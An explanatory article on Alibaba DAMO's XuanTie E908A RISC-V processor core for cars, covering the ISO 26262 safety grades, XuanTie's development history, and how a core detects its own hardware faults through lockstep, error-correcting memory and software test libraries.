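# The XuanTie E908A, Alibaba's RISC-V processor core for cars, and its roadmap for self-driving and robots

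## Licensed processor designs, RISC-V and safety grades in cars

Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, announced the XuanTie E908A, a processor design for safety-related computers in cars, at the RISC-V China Summit in Shenzhen on October 19, 2026. DAMO says the design supports two of the car industry's safety grades, ASIL-B and ASIL-D. It also plans the C950A, a much faster design for self-driving cars and robots, by the end of 2027, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026).

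The E908A is a processor design, also called a core or processor IP (short for "intellectual property"). A chipmaker licenses the core and builds it into its own chip, alongside memory and other circuits. Press reports sometimes blur the distinction between core and chip. The headline of 凤凰网科技's *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A* (2026) puts the Chinese word for "chip" before the E908A's name, though the article describes XuanTie as a brand of processor IP. The distinction is important for safety because much of the work that makes a car computer safe happens after the core's designer has finished.

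### Instruction sets and who owns them

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another point in the program. A compiled program runs only on processors that use the instruction set it was compiled for, so a chipmaker's choice of instruction set determines which compilers, operating systems and tools it can use. RISC-V International, the Swiss-based nonprofit that maintains the RISC-V instruction set, compares its specification to a dictionary, which defines words but cannot run a program. Someone still has to design the circuits that carry out the commands. This design, called the microarchitecture, determines how fast a core is, how much power it draws and how it handles faults.

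In practice, the x86 instruction set used in PCs belongs to Intel and AMD. TechSpot's *AMD and Intel are working together to standardize the future of x86* describes them as the two remaining companies that design and make x86 processors. A cross-licensing agreement lets each use the other's patents. Tom's Hardware's *AMD could block the sale of Intel due to a cross-licensing agreement* explains that the agreement ends immediately if either company merges or changes hands.

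Arm, a British company, runs a more open business. It licenses each core to many customers and charges each a fraction of what it would cost to develop the core alone, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Customers typically also pay a royalty on every chip that contains the design. In the year to March 2026, Arm earned $2.6 billion from royalties and $2.3 billion from license fees, according to heise online's *ARM*. A normal license for a closed instruction set covers the commands and the finished core as one package, which the customer may not modify. Semiconductor Engineering's *Open Source Vs. Commercial RISC-V Licensing Models* notes that owners of closed instruction sets have very rarely let customers design their own compatible cores, and have charged heavily when they did.

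RISC-V, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010, requires neither that fee nor that permission. Anyone may design and sell a RISC-V core and keep its source code secret. Only use of the RISC-V trademark requires membership of RISC-V International.

RISC-V saves a chipmaker the licence fee for the instruction set, but not the cost of designing a processor. RISC-V International warns that a working processor needs further IP, which may carry a fee. A chipmaker without its own design team can use an open-source core or pay for a commercial one. According to Codasip's *Open source vs commercial RISC-V licensing models* (2020), a commercial licence provides a warranty, protection against legal claims and a commitment to fix bugs. Codasip sells cores, so it has an interest in the comparison, but such support matters more in cars, where a chipmaker also needs documents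 that show how the core behaves when it fails. Some open-source designs do have safety features. *SentryCore* (Rogenmoser, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2024) describes one from ETH Zurich with three RISC-V cores in lockstep, meaning that they run the same program so that a fault in one shows up as a mismatch.

### From a core to a car

Getting a processor core into a car involves four kinds of company. The core designer supplies the design and its documentation. The chipmaker combines the core with memory, network interfaces and other blocks, then has a factory produce the chip. A parts supplier, known as a "tier 1", mounts the chip on a circuit board, adds software and sells the result as an electronic control unit. The carmaker connects that unit to sensors, brakes and motors and sells the vehicle. As an example of the first step, the chipmaker Arkmicro agreed to build car cores from SiFive,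 an American RISC-V company, into its high-end automotive chips.

Companies along the same chain share responsibility for safety. The carmaker knows the vehicle, so it determines what could go wrong on the road and passes requirements down to its suppliers. The suppliers send back evidence that they have met those requirements, and the carmaker is responsible for the complete car. Dividing this work is awkward in practice. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), an engineering paper written soon after the car industry's safety standard first appeared, already described the division among carmaker, tier 1 and chip supplier as one of the challenges in applying the standard.

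DAMO has three places in the car in mind for the E908A, which 钛媒体's *达摩院发布车规增强处理器玄铁E908A* lists as safety islands, domain controllers and vehicle gateways.

A safety island is a separate, well-protected part of a larger chip. The main processors in a self-driving computer run software too complex to trust on its own, so a small core in the island monitors them. For example, it might check for a regular signal from the main processors and start an emergency stop if the signal fails to arrive. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists the island's tasks as watchdog functions, fault detection, emergency state changes and enforcing safety rules.

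A domain controller takes over the functions of many small control units in one area of the car, such as the chassis or the body. A gateway passes messages between the car's internal networks, such as those for the brakes and the dashboard, and blocks unauthorized messages.

These jobs need a processor that always responds on time, but not an especially fast one. SiFive, for instance, markets a mid-range 32-bit core for safety islands and domain controllers. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, shows why timing matters. It examined what would happen if each of a brake controller's commands came too early or too late, or lasted too long or too short a time. One example is antilock braking, in which the controller lowers the brake pressure when a wheel slips so that the tire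 can grip again. If it keeps lowering the pressure after the grip has returned, the car may brake too little or swerve.

A safety engineer has to know the longest time a task can take, and will accept a slower core to get a firm limit. High average speed does not guarantee such a limit, because fast processors keep recently used data close at hand and predict which instruction comes next. When the data is not there or the prediction is wrong, the same code takes longer to run. Companies that sell real-time designs therefore advertise short, bounded delays. SentryCore can switch tasks in under 110 clock cycles, or less than 0.22 microseconds at an illustrative 500 megahertz.

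Domain controllers add a complication because they run important and unimportant software on one chip. According to *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026), such a chip must guarantee that a fault in an ungraded function does not disturb a graded one, and that urgent tasks meet their deadlines even while others compete for the same memory. The core alone cannot guarantee either. For instance, many chips have circuits that copy data without involving the core, and these can bypass protections on the core's side.

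### How ISO 26262 assigns a grade

The safety grades come from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety concerns hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when it works as designed, so a self-driving computer with no fault can misjudge a scene without breaching ISO 26262.

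The current edition dates from 2018. On October 14, 2026, five days before DAMO's announcement, ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on draft parts of the next edition. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date. The draft exempts systems and components already under development when the new edition is published.

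To assign a safety grade, called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), analysts start with a vehicle-level hazard and consider it in many driving situations. For each situation, they judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs, and whether the driver or others nearby could still avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
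| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

A lookup table in the standard converts the three classes into a grade. For classes from 1 upward, its 36 entries depend only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary good practice is enough. A total of 10, and therefore a D, requires the top class on all three scales.

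Becker and colleagues analyzed a D case and a milder one for their brake system. In the D case, the driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 kilometers an hour, in heavy traffic on a road with moderate bends, and the brake system loses control of the car's forward motion. The car could hit another vehicle or a fixed object, and people could die (S3). Such situations can take up more than a tenth of driving time (E4), and the driver can do little once control is lost (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to a D.

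In the lower-graded case, the car turns or moves sideways when it should not. The driver swerves and brakes hard at 100 to 130 kilometers an hour, and a malfunction keeps the stability control from activating. The crash would be just as deadly (S3) and just as hard to avoid (C3), but drivers rarely make such a maneuver (E2). The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to grade B.

The team repeated the exercise over a set of 201 driving situations and, as the standard requires, kept the worst grade for each hazard. The grade for unwanted sideways motion stayed at B because, according to a footnote, the analysts assumed that the driver still had working steering. The same hazard could get a higher grade in an analysis of the steering system. An ASIL therefore applies to a requirement on a particular function in a particular vehicle. It also depends on judgment. For unintended acceleration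 on a motorway, one analyst chose C2 and another chose C3, which changes the grade by one letter, and they never agreed.

The letter then determines how strict the development process must be and how large a share of hardware faults the system has to catch.

### A core without a car

The method begins with a vehicle function such as braking or steering, which the standard calls an "item". A core designer has no item to start from, because the design may end up in a brake controller, a gateway or something nobody has planned yet.

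ISO 26262 deals with this through the "safety element out of context", which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as a safety-related element that is not developed for a specific item. The designer makes and documents assumptions about how the core will be used, derives safety requirements from them and builds the core to meet those requirements. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what comes with such an element, including failure analyses, a safety manual for integrators and the "assumptions of use", which are conditions the designer expects the finished system to meet, for example on timing or on safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle.

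Suppose a core's designer assumes that a circuit outside the core will detect within ten milliseconds that the core has stopped responding. The core's safety case depends on that circuit, but the designer does not build it. The chipmaker has to provide it, or require the tier 1 to do so, and then show that it reacts in time. If the circuit takes fifty milliseconds, the safety argument for that part of the core fails, even though the core has not changed. Microchip, a chipmaker, requires its customers to verify and fulfill every assumption about its components, so each sale passes the duty to the buyer.

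Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes the checks an integrator makes on a software element, and the same logic applies to a processor core. The integrator compares the designer's assumptions with the real system, and the element's requirements with those of the item. The integrator then tests that the element runs correctly on its target and works with everything around it. If something does not match, the integrator can add a safety mechanism, change the system, or ask the designer to alter the element and redo part of the analysis.

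A core that is ready for ASIL-D can thus sit in a chip that is not, and a sound chip can go into a badly designed brake system. Careful suppliers reflect this in their wording, as when Texas Instruments says one component "aids in achieving" integrity up to ASIL-B. News reports of the E908A were more direct. 第一财经's *阿里巴巴达摩院发布车规增强处理器玄铁E908A* (2026) relayed DAMO's statement that the core meets the ASIL-B and ASIL-D standards. HORIBA MIRA complains that people use the term "ASIL" too readily and without its context.

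The same firm points out that the standard was written for separate systems, such as one for braking and another for steering. A domain controller runs several of these systems on a single computer, so engineers must define the item before anyone can check a core's assumptions against it.

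## 2019 to September 2026: XuanTie grows from embedded cores to server-class designs

XuanTie began in a market far less demanding than cars. In April 2018 Alibaba bought C-SKY Microsystems, a Hangzhou company that designed small 32-bit cores for embedded chips in devices such as appliances and meters. According to Reuters' *Alibaba acquires Chinese chipmaker C-SKY Microsystems*, the purchase was meant to support Alibaba's "internet of things" business, which connects everyday devices to its cloud. Alibaba had already made a sizable investment in C-SKY, as Yoshida (2018) reported in *Alibaba Adds Embedded CPU Core Designer*.

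C-SKY had its own instruction set. According to Xinhua's *Alibaba buys Chip Manufacturer C-SKY Microsystems* (2018), it described itself as the only Chinese company selling embedded processors in volume with an instruction set of its own. The only company using an instruction set has to maintain the compilers and other tools for it, while companies using RISC-V can share that work. This may help explain why Alibaba's next processors used RISC-V.

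Zhao writes in *Alibaba acquires Chinese chip maker to lower dependence on outside suppliers* that DAMO Academy was also developing chips for neural networks at the time of the purchase. In September 2018 Alibaba combined DAMO's chip team with C-SKY to form a subsidiary, according to the investor site LongPort. The subsidiary is called T-Head in English and Pingtouge, a nickname for the honey badger, in Chinese. T-Head named its processors XuanTie, after a heavy sword of dark iron in Chinese tales.

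### The XuanTie 910

T-Head introduced its first product, the XuanTie 910, in July 2019. The AI news site Synced connected Alibaba's work on RISC-V with US sanctions on Huawei, which had led Arm to suspend Huawei's license that May. The project must have started before then, because a processor of this size takes more than two months to design, but the sanctions may have made RISC-V more attractive.

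Self-driving was among the intended uses of XuanTie cores from the beginning. *Alibaba Reveals 16-core RISC-V Chip* (Dahad, 2019) lists autonomous vehicles alongside AI, 5G and the internet of things. In *Xuantie-910* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), T-Head's engineers wrote that Alibaba was promoting XuanTie cores to outside customers for uses that included driver assistance. The paper also explains how the 910 core works.

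A processor handles each instruction in steps, such as fetching it from memory, decoding it and carrying it out. In a pipeline, separate circuits perform the steps, so several instructions are in progress at once. The 910's pipeline has 12 stages. Having this many stages allows a faster clock, because each stage does less work per clock cycle, but it also lengthens the delay when the processor wrongly predicts the next instruction. Each wrong prediction delays the 910 by at least seven cycles.

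The 910 also executes instructions out of order. Suppose a program fetches a number from memory, adds one to it, and then multiplies two other numbers that the core already holds. If the first number is slow to arrive, an in-order core delays both the addition and the multiplication. An out-of-order core does the multiplication while it waits. It still has to finalize the results in the original order, because otherwise an error would leave some later instructions done and some earlier ones not. The 910 therefore keeps a list of up to 192 unfinished instructions and finalizes their results in that order.

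Out-of-order execution raises average speed but makes timing less predictable, so a core like the 910 suits a self-driving car's main computer better than its safety island.

T-Head advertised a clock speed of 2.5 gigahertz and a score of 7.1 per megahertz on CoreMark, a benchmark for embedded processors. A score per megahertz measures how much work a core does in each clock tick. Chen and colleagues put SiFive's U74, until then the fastest RISC-V core, at 5.1, about level with Arm's Cortex-A55. But AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020) noted during a T-Head talk that CoreMark is small enough to fit entirely in the cache, the fast memory beside the core. The score is therefore of little use for predicting how well a core runs programs that often wait for main memory.

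The clock speed came from a simulation of the finished layout at a raised voltage. In a simulation at a lower voltage, the core ran at just over 2 gigahertz. The 910s in Alibaba's data centers in 2020 ran at only 200 megahertz. They were built on a few hundred FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. With T-Head's custom instructions, they still beat an Intel server processor by 20% per core on a blockchain task, though a result on one specialized task does not show how they compare in general computing. The hardware site Chips and Cheese later tested the core in a finished chip, and its *Alibaba/T-HEAD's Xuantie C910* describes the same 12-stage, out-of-order design.

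### Smaller cores and the series letters

T-Head was also adding cores less powerful than the 910. In 2020 its smallest core, the 902, was comparable to Arm's Cortex-M0+. The XuanTie 907 followed in May 2021, with a clock speed of just over 1 gigahertz and 3.8 CoreMark per megahertz, a little more than half the 910's score. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's chip arm unveils new processor* lists voice recognition, satellite positioning and storage control among the 907's uses. T-Head recommended it for real-time work such as industrial control, which is closer to what a brake controller or gateway does than any use in the 910's marketing.

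By October 2021 T-Head was putting letters before its core numbers. E marks microcontroller cores, which are used in small chips that control devices in real time. The training site RISC-V School describes the 907, now the E907, as a 32-bit core with a five-stage pipeline and a fast response to interrupts, the signals a sensor or timer sends when it needs the processor to act. C marks application cores, which are faster and can run a full operating system such as Linux. T-Head reused numbers across the two series, so the E906 and the C906 are different processors.

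The C908, which T-Head launched in November 2022, fits between the small C906 and the 910, by then called the C910. *XuanTie C908* (Liu, 2022) describes a nine-stage, dual-issue, in-order pipeline. A dual-issue core can start two instructions in the same clock cycle, as long as they are the next two in line. This design recovers some of the speed of an out-of-order core without the circuits that track and reorder instructions.

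Liu gives 52.8 milliwatts per gigahertz for each C908 core, while Chen and colleagues gave about 100 for the 910 on the same 12-nanometer manufacturing process. The C908 apparently needed about half the power at a given clock speed, though T-Head may not have measured the two cores in the same way. The C908 ran at up to 2 gigahertz. T-Head aimed it at cameras, voice assistants and virtual-reality headsets, and added instructions for running small neural networks.

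The E908A builds on a core called the E908, according to 网易's *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026). It does not descend from the C908, despite the shared number.

In October 2021, T-Head published the source code of four cores, the E902, E906, C906 and C910, along with software and tools. By then it had more than 150 customers and 500 licenses, and customers were already using XuanTie in fields including car electronics, according to Design & Reuse's *全球首次系列处理器全栈开源,平头哥推进RISC-V技术走向成熟* (2021).

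### From T-Head to DAMO

In March 2023 Meng Jianyi, then a vice president of T-Head, told a RISC-V conference that the architecture could soon move into car and AI chips. TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head foresees RISC-V to support more advanced scenarios in China* (2023) also mentions his plan for high-end products in 2024. XuanTie belonged to DAMO by the time those products appeared.

The date of the move is uncertain. A timeline attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026) says that T-Head's RISC-V team joined DAMO and Meng became the institute's chief scientist "after March 2023". Caixin labels the timeline as AI-generated, but other reports are consistent with it. In June 2023, the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's T-Head joins global initiative to develop RISC-V software ecosystem* still credited T-Head with eight RISC-V processors. In March 2024,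 DAMO was presenting new XuanTie designs to partners, so the change became visible between those two dates.

Caixin's timeline gives no reason for the move. Alibaba may have wanted T-Head to concentrate on AI chips, as it later did. T-Head now sells AI processors that compete with Nvidia's, and Caixin reported in January 2026 that Alibaba would spin it off for a stock market listing. DoNews' *平头哥*, a page of T-Head headlines, later carried a report that the listing would take place in Hong Kong in 2027 and raise $2 billion to $3 billion. XuanTie would presumably stay with Alibaba. But the spin-off plan became public long after the team had moved, so it is weak evidence of Alibaba's motive.

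### The C930 and the move toward servers

DAMO expected to launch its next fast core, the C930, in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's Damo Academy plans to launch latest version of its XuanTie RISC-V*. DAMO launched the core in early 2025 and called it its first "server-grade processor". The announcement did not include clock speeds, cache sizes or core counts. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba launches RISC-V-based XuanTie C930 server CPU* cites only an older figure from the Chinese press of 15 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, a retired test of general computing speed that RISC-V companies still quote.

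In October 2026 Meng gave scores of 12 for the C925, 17 for the C930 and 22 for the C950, the faster core DAMO launched in March. 网易 reports these numbers without a unit, but they must be points per gigahertz, since the C950's total is above 70 in the same article. If the older figure was accurate, the C930 improved slightly between the rumors and the finished design.

Tom's Hardware promised a chip that month in its headline, but a reader commented that the C930 is only a core. The same reader pointed to the C910, which was announced in July 2019, but computers containing it did not reach customers until July 2023 and January 2024.

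Meng's October 2026 account of the server business fits that pace. 网易 reports that partners were bringing chips for server management, networking and storage control toward mass production, and that he expected server products with the C950 in 2027. Most of the partners' chips support a server's main processor rather than replace it.

DAMO was still adding features that server customers expect. In July 2026 Meng presented a form of multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once. The programs normally compete for the core's circuits, so a busy one can slow the others. 快科技's *CPU重回C位！玄铁在RISC-V上搞出空间多线程* (2026) explains that XuanTie's version gives each program a fixed share instead, which keeps delays short and steady. DAMO intends it for data centers that run AI agents.

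### Six billion chips

XuanTie's sales look very different from its recent launches. At the RISC-V China Summit on October 19, 2026, Meng said that chipmakers had shipped more than 6 billion chips with XuanTie cores. This is a running total of customers' chips, not a count of processors Alibaba made or licenses it sold. According to 网易, the chips are in many kinds of embedded products. Meng named microcontrollers, wireless connections, display control, audio and video, and security.

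The total had passed 2 billion in May 2021 and 2.5 billion that October, so customers shipped about 3.5 billion more over the next five years, or about 700 million a year. By March 2026, XuanTie cores were in more than 200 mass-produced chip models, as 李 (2026) reported in *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片*. If both counts cover the same cores, the average model has sold around 30 million copies, which is plausible for cheap parts in household electronics.

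It is less clear which cores the total includes. In 2020, Chen and colleagues expected a volume of 15 million units by the end of 2022, but T-Head reported more than a hundred times as many the following spring. Their forecast probably covered only the 910, while the billions were mostly small cores. The billions may also include C-SKY's older designs, which did not use RISC-V. 网易 describes all 6 billion as RISC-V chips, but 凤凰网科技 and 钛媒体's *阿里达摩院孟建熠：玄铁芯片目前已经稳定出货超60亿颗* (2026) call them only XuanTie chips.

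None of these reports gives a separate number for cars. The total is good evidence that chipmakers can build working products from XuanTie cores and that DAMO can support many customers, but it is poor evidence of safety in a vehicle, because a core in a Bluetooth speaker can fail without anyone recording the fault or tracing its cause.

### The R908A and the "first" automotive core

DAMO had announced a core for cars well before the E908A. At the C930 launch in early 2025, it said three more designs would follow: the C908X for AI, the XL200 for high-speed connections and the R908A for automotive use. DAMO's R series is harder to define than the other two. The R may mean real-time, as it does in Arm's core names, which would fit a car processor.

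The fate of the R908A is unclear. DAMO may have dropped it, supplied it to customers without a public launch, or turned it into the E908A. The last would explain why both names end in "908A". But 凤凰网科技 still listed an R series among XuanTie's products in October 2026, so DAMO had not renamed the whole series. 网易 describes the E908A as filling a gap in the XuanTie range, which suggests the R908A had not already filled it.

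Alibaba offered an earlier XuanTie core, the 910, for cars in 2019, and T-Head claimed customers in car electronics two years later. The E908A was therefore not the first XuanTie core offered for cars, though 凤凰网科技 and 钛媒体 both called it DAMO's first "automotive-enhanced" chip in October 2026. The 910 even had some protection against errors, because its shared cache could detect corrupted data. But a safety grade requires a core to catch faults throughout its circuits, and the E908A may well be the first XuanTie core that DAMO launched with such a grade.

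## How a car processor detects its own faults

A correctly designed core can still fail on the road because parts of its circuit wear out or briefly malfunction. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for these random hardware faults, and separately sets strict rules for the development process to prevent design errors. To support a grade such as ASIL-B, a core designer has to estimate how often each part of the circuit will fail and show how many of those failures the core can detect.

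### Permanent and transient faults

A permanent fault is lasting damage, such as a broken wire or a transistor that no longer switches. Engineers usually model it as a "stuck-at" fault, in which one signal is always 0 or always 1. If the lowest output bit of an adder sticks at 0, every odd result comes out one too low. An error of one may be harmless in a speed reading, but if the highest bit sticks, the result can be far off.

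A transient fault leaves no damage. A particle of radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, and the circuit works normally again once the program writes a new value over it. Microchip calls this a soft failure, which a reset can clear. After a hard failure, the system has to enter a safe state and await repair. Even for a soft failure, a reset may come too late, because a wrong brake command can leave the core within microseconds. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), which models computers that guide automated cars, assumes that a restart clears every transient fault, so it counts only the transient faults that directly cause a system failure.

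Engineers measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. A core rated at 100 FIT would fail on average once in 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of continuous running. But a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year total 400 million hours, so their cores would fail about 40 times a year.

Texas Instruments (2021) publishes such estimates for a chip that connects a control unit to a car's internal network. The total is 19.31 FIT: 8.13 from permanent faults in the silicon, 1.20 from transient faults and 9.98 from faults in the package around the silicon. Transient faults probably account for a larger share in a processor, because it stores far more bits.

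### The hardware targets

The first target concerns faults that can cause danger on their own. If no safety mechanism covers a part of the circuit, a dangerous fault there is a single-point fault. If a mechanism covers the part but misses some of its dangerous faults, the missed ones are residual faults. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for building safety arguments, gives the formula for the single-point fault metric (SPFM), which in words is:

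SPFM = 1 − (single-point failure rate + residual failure rate) ÷ total failure rate of the safety-related hardware

The metric weights faults by likelihood, so a large block that fails often counts more than a small one that rarely fails.

Suppose a core has a failure rate of 100 FIT, all of it in safety-related circuits. An analysis finds that 20% of the faults are harmless, perhaps because they change a value that nothing reads. That leaves 80 FIT of dangerous faults. If the core's tests catch 88% of these, they miss 9.6 FIT. The metric is 1 − 9.6 ÷ 100, or 90.4%, just above the ASIL-B target of 90%.

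The 88% in this example is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanisms catch. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO*, published by In Compliance Magazine, says the industry's literature rarely explains the idea well. Diagnostic coverage is easy to confuse with the single-point metric, but the two are equal only if no faults are harmless. If the analysis had classed 30% of the faults as harmless instead of 20%, the same tests would have missed 8.4 FIT and the metric would have risen to 91.6%, although the core would still have caught 88% of its dangerous faults. DAMO's figure of "above 90%" for the E908A is therefore hard to judge without knowing which faults the analysis counted as harmless.

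| | ASIL-B | ASIL-C | ASIL-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Overall failure rate | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |
| Missed faults allowed in the example core | 10 FIT | 3 FIT | 1 FIT |
| Diagnostic coverage the example core needs | 87.5% | 96.25% | 98.75% |

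The first three rows come from ISO 26262, which recommends the values for B and requires designers to set targets for C and D. The last two rows follow from the example. Going from B to D raises the metric by only nine points, but the core must miss a tenth as many dangerous faults, 1 FIT instead of 10 FIT out of a total of 80 FIT.

The latent-fault metric covers faults that do no harm until another fault joins them. Many of these are in the safety mechanisms themselves. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* separates the active part of a mechanism, where a fault can cause danger directly, from the passive part, where it takes a second fault. A circuit that corrects data on its way to the core is active, because if it breaks it can corrupt good data. An alarm that can no longer go off is passive. The car drives normally with a dead alarm, but the next fault in the core will go undetected.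 The formula is:

Latent-fault metric = 1 − latent failure rate ÷ (total failure rate − single-point failure rate − residual failure rate)

In the example core, subtracting the missed 9.6 FIT leaves 90.4 FIT. The core reaches the 60% required for ASIL-B only if no more than about 36 FIT of that stays hidden. Designers usually reduce the hidden part by testing the safety mechanisms each time the car starts.

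Both metrics are ratios, so a core with a very high failure rate could meet them and still fail too often. The third target, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), therefore limits the actual rate of dangerous failures. It is roughly the sum of the single-point and residual failure rates, plus a small amount for pairs of faults. For example, if a circuit fails at 50 FIT and its alarm silently fails at 50 FIT in a car that runs for 10,000 hours, the chance of both failing adds at most about 0.025 FIT.

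This target applies to all the hardware behind one safety goal, such as "the car must not brake by itself". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT. In an ASIL-D function, which has a limit of 10 FIT, that leaves 7 FIT for the sensors, motors and everything else. The example core's 9.6 FIT would fit easily within ASIL-B's limit of 100 FIT but would use up nearly all of ASIL-D's.

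A chip can also have a low failure rate but a poor single-point metric. The network chip from Texas Instruments has an overall rate of only 3.67 FIT, well within the limit for ASIL D, but its single-point metric is 80.75%, too low even for ASIL B. For transient faults alone, the metric is 50%. The chip can still be used because the system around it can add further checks.

A chip's safety metrics can also get worse if the surrounding system breaks the assumptions of use. 央广网's *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (2026) quotes an example from the safety team at Novosense, a Chinese chipmaker. Suppose the safety manual assumes an external watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when the chip stops responding. If the customer relies on the chip's internal watchdog instead, the calculated metrics no longer hold.

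### Two cores in lockstep

The most direct way to catch a core's faults is to build a second copy of the core and compare their outputs. In this design, called dual-core lockstep, both cores receive the same instructions and data. The second core usually runs a couple of clock cycles behind the first, so a small buffer delays the first core's outputs by the same number of cycles before a comparator checks them against the second core's. If the outputs differ by even one bit, the comparator signals an error.

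The alarm shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the chip typically blocks the outputs and resets both cores. If a transient fault caused the mismatch, the cores agree again after the restart. If the mismatch returns, the fault is probably permanent and the system has to stay in its safe state. SentryCore, the open-source design from ETH Zurich, uses a third core to identify the faulty one, because two matching results can outvote a wrong one.

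The delay between the cores protects against common-cause faults, in which one event disturbs both at once. If the supply voltage dips for a single clock cycle, two cores running without a delay would be carrying out the same operation and might make the same mistake, which the comparator would not detect because their outputs match. The delay makes the dip hit the cores at different points in the program, so their errors are likely to differ. *SafeLS* (2023), which presents an open-source lockstep version of a commercial RISC-V core, gives common-cause failures as the reason safety-critical systems need lockstep.

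The delay between the two cores does not protect against every fault that affects both. A mistake in the core's design produces the same wrong answer in both copies, and only careful development and testing guard against such mistakes. A clock that runs too fast for a long time can also affect both cores. Chip designers add separate monitors for the clock and the supply voltage, and often place the two cores some distance apart on the silicon.

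Lockstep suits the strictest grade because it continuously checks the core's outputs for both transient and permanent faults. Li Weili, a processor architect at DAMO, described its drawbacks at a car chip conference on September 16, 2026, a month before the E908A's launch. According to Gasgoo's *Alibaba DAMO Academy’s Li Weili* (2026), he said that ASIL-D systems typically use dual-core lockstep, and that it doubles the area and power consumption. The doubling applies only to the core, so if the core takes up a tenth of a microcontroller, a second one makes the chip about a tenth larger.

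A split-lock design makes better use of the second core because the two cores can run in lockstep for a brake function, or separately for work that needs speed more than safety. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) notes that Arm's dual-core design fixes this choice at reset, so one chip can serve both kinds of product but cannot switch modes during a task.

The paper's own design, a RISC-V cluster for use in space, can regroup its cores while it runs. The circuits for this add about 9% to the area of a 12-core cluster. Another RISC-V design in its comparison, with four cores that can form lockstep pairs, needed up to 17.9% more area. Both figures are far below Li's doubling because the cores are already there for other work. Pairing the cores reduces speed, however, since 12 cores working in pairs can run only six programs at a time.

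### Error-correcting memory

The two cores in a lockstep pair often share one memory. If a bit in that memory flips, both cores read the same wrong value and their outputs still match, so the memory needs its own protection.

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. For a 32-bit number, seven extra bits are enough to correct any single wrong bit and to detect any two. When the core reads the number, a circuit recalculates the extra bits and compares them with the stored ones. The pattern of differences shows which bit flipped, and the circuit flips it back. Seven bits for every 32 add about 22% to the memory, compared with 100% for a second copy. The method relies on memory returning exactly what was stored, so it is hard to apply to the core's calculating circuits, whose outputs are supposed to differ from their inputs.

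If a flipped bit goes uncorrected for weeks, a second bit in the same number may flip too, making the number impossible to repair. Many systems therefore read through the whole memory at intervals and correct the errors they find.

Designers need a way to test this protection, because a real bit flip may not occur for years. *Trikarenos* (2023) describes a fault-tolerant RISC-V microcontroller for small satellites in which software can deliberately leave a wrong value in memory by blocking writes to individual bits. On-chip counters then show whether the error detectors found it. Test circuits can also read out the complete state of each core and replace it with a faulty one.

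### Software test libraries

For ASIL-B, Li said, designers usually do without a second core. They rely instead on a software test library (STL), a set of short programs with which the core tests its own circuits. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) contrasts such libraries with built-in hardware tests, during which the chip is unavailable. A library sits in memory beside the normal programs and runs only when the relevant part of the chip is free. A test goes as follows:

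1. The operating software pauses its normal work and starts one test program.
2. The program feeds chosen values into one part of the core. To test a multiplier, for example, it multiplies pairs of numbers that together make as many internal signals as possible take both the value 0 and the value 1.
3. It combines the results into a single number and compares that with a reference from a fault-free core.
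4. If the numbers match, normal work resumes. If they differ, the software reports an error and the system moves to a safe state. If the core is too damaged to finish the test, an external watchdog runs out of time and triggers the same reaction.

Such tests can find permanent faults, because the damage is still there when the test runs, but they miss most transient faults. A flipped bit may spoil one calculation and disappear a microsecond later, so a test that runs 20 milliseconds afterward won't detect it.

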